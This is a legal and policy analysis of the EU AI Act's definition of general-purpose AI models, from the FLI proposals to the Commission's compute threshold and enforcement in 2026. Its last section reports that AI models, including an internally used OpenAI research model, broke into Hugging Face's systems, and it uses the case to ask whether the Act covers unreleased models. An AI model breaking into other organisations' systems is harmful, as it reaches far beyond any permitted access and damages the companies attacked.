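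**Quantity** means counting the tasks that a system can do in principle. The count depends on which list of tasks is used. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements, grouped into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. The longer O\*NET list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so ten tasks on that list might cover only a narrow range of abilities. Someone would also have to keep the list up to date, and BIG-bench would be of little use for robots.

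**Performance** means measuring how well a system does its tasks. This avoids counting a simple autocomplete program as able to write complex reports just because it could, in theory, produce one word by word. Regulators could use existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. But they would have to agree on which benchmarks to use and what score was good enough, and some benchmarks are misleading measures of what they are meant to test. Developers might also misrepresent what their systems can do.

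**Adaptability** is how easily a system learns new tasks. Regulators could check whether a system performs a new task well after seeing few or no examples. This test works for images, video and physical environments as well as text. However, some systems without a fixed purpose cannot learn certain tasks from so few examples, so failing the test would not prove that a system has a fixed purpose.

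**Emergence** means that new abilities appear as developers make a system larger. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, may do tasks that a model of the same design with one billion cannot. A model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), may likewise do tasks that one trained with 10²⁰ cannot. Uuk and colleagues cited more than 100 examples from language models, including causal judgement and questions about physics. If even the developer does not know all of a model's abilities, nobody can limit it to a fixed set of tasks. But regulators cannot always recognise such a system in advance, and most of the evidence came from language models. Triguero and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether those models had emergent abilities on unseen tasks.

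Uuk and colleagues recommended that the EU set a threshold for each of the four approaches and classify a system as general-purpose if it passed any one of them. This would make the rules harder to avoid, because a company would have to keep its system below all four thresholds. But the easiest test would decide most borderline cases. An image classifier that learned new categories from a handful of pictures might pass on adaptability alone, even though it could only classify images. Uuk and colleagues wanted to exclude narrow systems and said that the four approaches worked best together, but both positions are hard to reconcile with a rule that requires passing only one test. They also suggested no specific thresholds, so a provider with a borderline system still could not have told whether it counted as general-purpose.

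### Parliament's definition and the question of influence

Two weeks later, on 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position defined a general-purpose AI system as one that could be "used in and adapted to a wide range of applications" other than those its developers had "intentionally and specifically designed" it for, as quoted in the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023).

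Both Parliament's definition and the FLI paper's include "intentionally and specifically", but Parliament's uses "applications" where the paper uses "tasks", and "designed" where it uses "trained". "Applications" is probably broader and might cover the image classifiers that the paper excluded. "Designed" brings back some of the problem of relying on developers' intentions, because a developer could claim to have designed its model for almost anything, though "specifically" makes that harder to argue.

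Parliament's wording is stricter in another respect. The paper's definition requires a system to perform a range of tasks, including some it was not trained for, whereas Parliament's requires a wide range of applications, all beyond what the system was designed for. A system with many planned uses and two or three unplanned ones would meet the paper's definition but perhaps not Parliament's.

The definition had little effect on who had which duties, because Parliament attached its main new duties to a separate category, foundation models. It defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many "distinctive tasks". According to Boine and Rolnick, providers of these models had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their data for bias, limit energy use, write documentation for companies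 further down the supply chain, and register the model in an EU database. Parliament used the term "general purpose AI system" mostly in the rule on when a company that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider.

Parliament had time to borrow from the FLI working paper by Gutierrez and colleagues, which appeared eight months before the vote. Gahntz and Pershan quoted it the month after it appeared, so people trying to influence the Act were reading it. "Intentionally and specifically" is also an unusual phrase, so borrowing, perhaps through another document, seems likelier than coincidence. But no known amendment, meeting record or negotiator's statement names the paper as the source, and the five authors claimed only that Parliament's definition resembled theirs.

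### FLI's text for the final negotiations

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they agree on the final text of a law. In July 2023, Brakel and Uuk set out the wording FLI wanted, which they described as a combination of the Council's and Parliament's definitions. They did not claim that Parliament had taken anything from FLI.

They kept the Council's clause that a system counts however it reaches the market, including as open-source software. They also kept "used in", "adapted to" and "intentionally and specifically designed" from Parliament's text. They replaced "applications" with "distinct and downstream tasks" and wrote "including some" before the condition about design, as in the 2022 paper, but did not restore "trained".

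Brakel and Uuk called the word "distinct" crucial to capturing "only the most disruptive systems", but one word is unlikely to do this. Translating and summarising are distinct tasks, and a small, unremarkable language model can do both. The definition has no minimum size or standard of performance, so it would cover that model along with GPT-4.

They added a sentence to the definition to make clear that general-purpose systems could be foundation models and could generate text, images and other content. FLI did not want the law to focus too narrowly on ChatGPT. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that GPT-4 could also control robots, and that chemists had recently adapted a language model to synthesise molecules.

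They opposed a separate class of foundation models because it might distort the market. If models that other companies could build on had heavier duties, a developer might temporarily stop small European companies from using its model in their products. Many developers also do not decide in advance whether they will sell a model directly or through other companies' products. A table in the paper illustrated the problem by listing GPT-4 as a foundation model but not Claude, because Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product. The table had a question mark for Gemini, which Google DeepMind had not yet released.

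The table weakens the argument because it classifies Claude by how Anthropic sold it. Parliament's definition depended on a model's training data, its generality and whether it "can be adapted", not on how it was sold. Boine and Rolnick listed Claude as a foundation model alongside GPT-4. On that reading, a developer could not have avoided the extra duties just by refusing to let other companies build on its model.

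In case the negotiators kept the separate class anyway, Brakel and Uuk offered another definition of a foundation model, as one designed for generality of output that "can accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a wide range of distinct" tasks. The wording almost exactly matches the 2022 paper's, without the condition about training. They left out Parliament's "broad data at scale" because future developers might train general models in simulated environments and rely less on large datasets. The same objection applies to Engler and Renda's definition.

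FLI wanted Parliament's duties for foundation models to apply to all general-purpose systems, and asked for several more:

- **Customer checks.** Developers would ask customers how they planned to use or modify the system and check regularly that they kept to this. If a developer found a risk, it could ask the customer to change its use of the system, or restrict or withdraw access.
- **Outside assessment.** FLI repeated its 2022 proposal for a review by a notified body.
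- **Logs.** Developers would build in automatic record-keeping, and companies using the system would report risky events to them.
- **No opt-out.** The Act would drop the Council's clause that released developers who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions.

In the hiring example, the developer would have to ask the recruitment firm what it was building and follow up after the tool was in use. The firm would still be responsible for human oversight and for testing the tool on applicants. Brakel and Uuk said that companies using a system were best placed to meet these requirements, which brought FLI's position close to Mozilla's.

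The customer checks make sense when a company rents out its model, because it knows who its customers are and can cut them off. They hardly work for open-source software, which FLI's definition expressly included. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn who uses it and cannot take it back. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* agreed that the rules should cover systems without one specific intended purpose, but asked for proportionate obligations for open-source developers. FLI defended its duties by saying the providers were the largest and best-resourced companies in the world. That was true of the companies it had in mind, but its definition would also have covered a university group that released a small language model for free.

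## The definition in the final Act and its application, 2023–2026

By the autumn of 2023, the negotiators' main dispute was over foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and that model makers should follow codes of conduct instead. Parliament insisted on binding duties. The December deal dropped the term "foundation model" but kept Parliament's idea of regulating the trained model itself, separately from any product built on it. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model. Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have heavier duties, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

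Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. GPT-3 is therefore a model, although the 2022 paper called it a system, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 is a system. In the hiring example, the developer is responsible for the language model, and the recruitment firm is responsible for the tool that ranks applicants.

### Article 3(63), part by part

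A general-purpose AI model must have "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Other companies must also be able to integrate it into a variety of products. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, including as open source. It leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

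The Act does not define "significant generality". The recitals largely equate generality with a wide range of tasks, though significant generality could be a separate requirement, which a model that performs many tasks in one narrow field would fail. As a rough guide, under recital 98 a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, such as predicting hidden words. The recital doesn't define "large". Self-supervision isn't required, since recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example.

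The word "competently" is new in the final Act. GPT-4's poor chess presumably counted as accomplishing a task under the 2022 definition, but it probably would not count as performing one competently. The Act sets no standard of competence, so providers still have to judge whether a model performs a task well enough.

Lawmakers cared about these models because they can be integrated into other products, but that criterion excludes very few models. For example, hospitals and factories can both build an image classifier into their software.

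The Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" is more likely to have come from Parliament's text, which had "distinctive tasks", than from FLI. Recitals 98 and 99 still have "distinctive", so someone may have corrected the word in the article but not in the recitals. FLI's 2022 proposal also used "distinct tasks", and the longer phrase matches the alternative definition of a foundation model that FLI offered in July 2023. Whether FLI had anything to do with the correction is unknown.

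The final Act drops the condition about untrained tasks. This makes the definition easier to enforce, because a regulator no longer needs the training records. The definition also now covers a model deliberately trained for hundreds of tasks, which would have been fixed-purpose under the 2022 definition. But it is less clear how many tasks a system must perform to qualify. The program for skin cancer and potholes now falls outside the definition only because two tasks are not a wide range, and it is hard to say whether a program with twenty tasks would too.

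### What remains of the general-purpose system

Article 3(66) still defines a general-purpose AI system, as a system that is based on a general-purpose model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The interpreter assembled from a speech recogniser, a translation program and a speech synthesiser therefore cannot be a general-purpose system if none of the three is a general-purpose model, whatever the parts can do together.

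The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. The European Commission considers the definitions of a system and a model sufficient to cover them, since an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

Most of the duties for systems still depend on intended purpose, so the argument about broad systems has come back in the guidance. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A company that sells a general chatbot would have to state in its documents that the chatbot is not for use in hiring, or accept the high-risk duties. Developers had much the same choice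 under the Council's 2022 text.

### The Commission's threshold

Developers cannot easily tell whether a new model has "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, give a criterion that is easier to check. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

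The Commission declined to list the tasks a model must perform because these models have too many possible uses. It also considered standard tests, but in the April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, called them "too immature" for reliable classification. The Commission therefore turned down two of the approaches that Uuk and colleagues had wanted to combine in 2023, counting tasks and measuring performance, though it may use tests later. It admits that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It says it singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities.

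For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one billion parameters, the size in recital 98, reaches the threshold when 6 × 10⁹ × D = 10²³, so D is about 1.7 × 10¹³, or 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on less than a fiftieth of that data, about 300 billion tokens, but it passes the threshold because it had 175 billion parameters. Its training compute was 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

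The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²², which a billion-parameter model reaches when trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The European Commission raised it tenfold because several of the small models it had used as reference points came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research. It thought these models did not represent those the Act was meant to cover.

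Even the new reference models do not fit recital 98 very well. One has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the size in the recital, and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount of data by most standards. Yet its training compute, 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its training compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, exceeds the threshold.

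A compute threshold can also miss small models trained to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the model's own parameters, so the much larger amount used to train the large model does not count. The small model might do a wide range of tasks well and still be under 10²³.

The criterion is only indicative and has exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it meets both conditions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to compose songs from written lyrics meets the criterion because it technically generates speech, but the Commission would exclude it if it can do nothing else. The Commission would exclude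 a sound-effects model for the same reason if it can produce speech but cannot keep it consistent over a brief conversation. This second example is almost the only indication of what "competently" means.

The threshold reduces the number of providers who have to decide what counts as a distinct task and how many tasks are enough. Because of the exceptions, providers with borderline models still have to decide this, as they did in 2022.

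The guidelines also treat a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new general-purpose model, but, as a rough rule, only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the recruitment firm fine-tuned GPT-3 on old CVs, it would reach that threshold at about 100 billion tokens, or 100 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. A small firm would not come near that, so it would have duties for its hiring tool but not for the model.

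### The same cases under both tests

The 2022 definition and the Commission's guidelines classify most familiar products the same way, but for different reasons. The guidelines include no example of an image classifier or a robot controller, so how they classify those two is inferred from their criterion and its exceptions.

| Model | 2022 definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | General-purpose, because it does tasks nobody trained it for | General-purpose: about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and generates text |
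| Speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Fixed-purpose, because its developer trained it for its one task | Meets the criterion, but excluded if it can only transcribe |
| Image classifier | Fixed-purpose | Not general-purpose: generates neither language nor images, and its tasks are narrow |
| Model trained only for chess or video games | The paper lists MuZero as general-purpose, but its own test suggests otherwise | Not general-purpose, even with 10²⁴ FLOP |
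| Robot controller that learns unfamiliar tasks | General-purpose if the tasks are distinct | Fails the criterion, but could qualify as an exception |

The paper should have excluded MuZero too, so the disagreement over games is smaller than it looks. The two definitions would differ on a single network that learned hundreds of games and then played new ones without further training. Under the 2022 definition, that network would be general-purpose if each game is a distinct task. The Commission groups chess and video games as a "narrow set of tasks", so the network would probably fall outside the Act's definition however many games it mastered.

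Robots are the harder case. A controller that could cook, clean and repair machines would have a good claim to generality, but the criterion would suggest that it is not general-purpose because it generates no language. Its developer would have to recognise it as an exception. In practice, this problem may not arise for many such controllers because they may include a language model.

The developer's purpose in training also still matters to some extent. Eight of the Commission's nine examples of excluded models begin with a model "trained specifically" for something. The Commission treats specialised training as a sign that a model is narrow, whereas in 2022 it was part of the test.

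### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

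In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page about the most advanced models, the AI Office described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. It nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and asked about security and copyright practices. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, takes them as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria. The requests are unlikely to clarify the boundary of the definition, because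 it plainly covers the main providers of large language models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027. In the hiring example, the developer of the language model has had duties since 2025, but the recruitment firm's duties start more than two years later. The original draft would have made the firm responsible for everything. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. According to a recital in the text circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), this supervision now extends to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group.

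The definition of a general-purpose model seems to have stayed the same. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated with the new dates, still refer to Article 3(63), and FLI's online copy of the Act still had the 2024 wording in October 2026. Mayer Brown's list of changes includes a narrower definition of "safety component" but nothing about general-purpose models.

Mayer Brown also dates the guidelines on these models to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. There is probably no new version, and the first date looks like a slip for 2025. The firm describes the same 10²³ criterion, and in May 2026 the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gave the date as 18 July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new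 transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from the end of July, links to the guidelines without announcing a revision.

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026) used the case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* to ask whether the Act covers models that their developers never release, and warned companies not to assume it doesn't.

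The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them for distribution or use there in the course of business. For AI systems, it also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. Because the Act does not apply "putting into service" to models, a developer could argue that a model it supplies to nobody is outside the law.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the matter an "open question" but finds this argument weak. To be of much use inside a company, a model needs tools, data and access to computers, which means building it into a system. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover in-house systems built on weaker models but exempt those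 built on the most capable ones, as the opposite reading implies.

A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Pistillo relies on that rule to discount a passage in recital 109, and a developer could use it to argue that recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" beyond the words of the article. Putting a system into service for one's own use covers only use "in the Union", so an American developer might avoid that provision by restricting a model to its staff in California.

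Recital 97 has its own exemption, for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission accordingly counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for this purpose or affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that used its own model to screen European job applicants would be covered, and one that used it to summarise meeting notes probably would not. Using a model to write code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify, though it looks more essential the more the company relies on it. The exemption may not matter for the most capable models, since the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to their obligations under the Act.

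Developers might also claim the Act's exemption for models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development, but Pistillo argues that it does not cover research aimed at products. He compares EU chemicals law, under which research counts as scientific only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. AI has no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit, so the comparison is more useful for small experiments than for a model that hundreds of employees use every day.

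Article 3(63) separately excludes models used for research before release, and recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Such a model would be excluded while staff were only testing it, but perhaps not once they began using it for their ordinary work.
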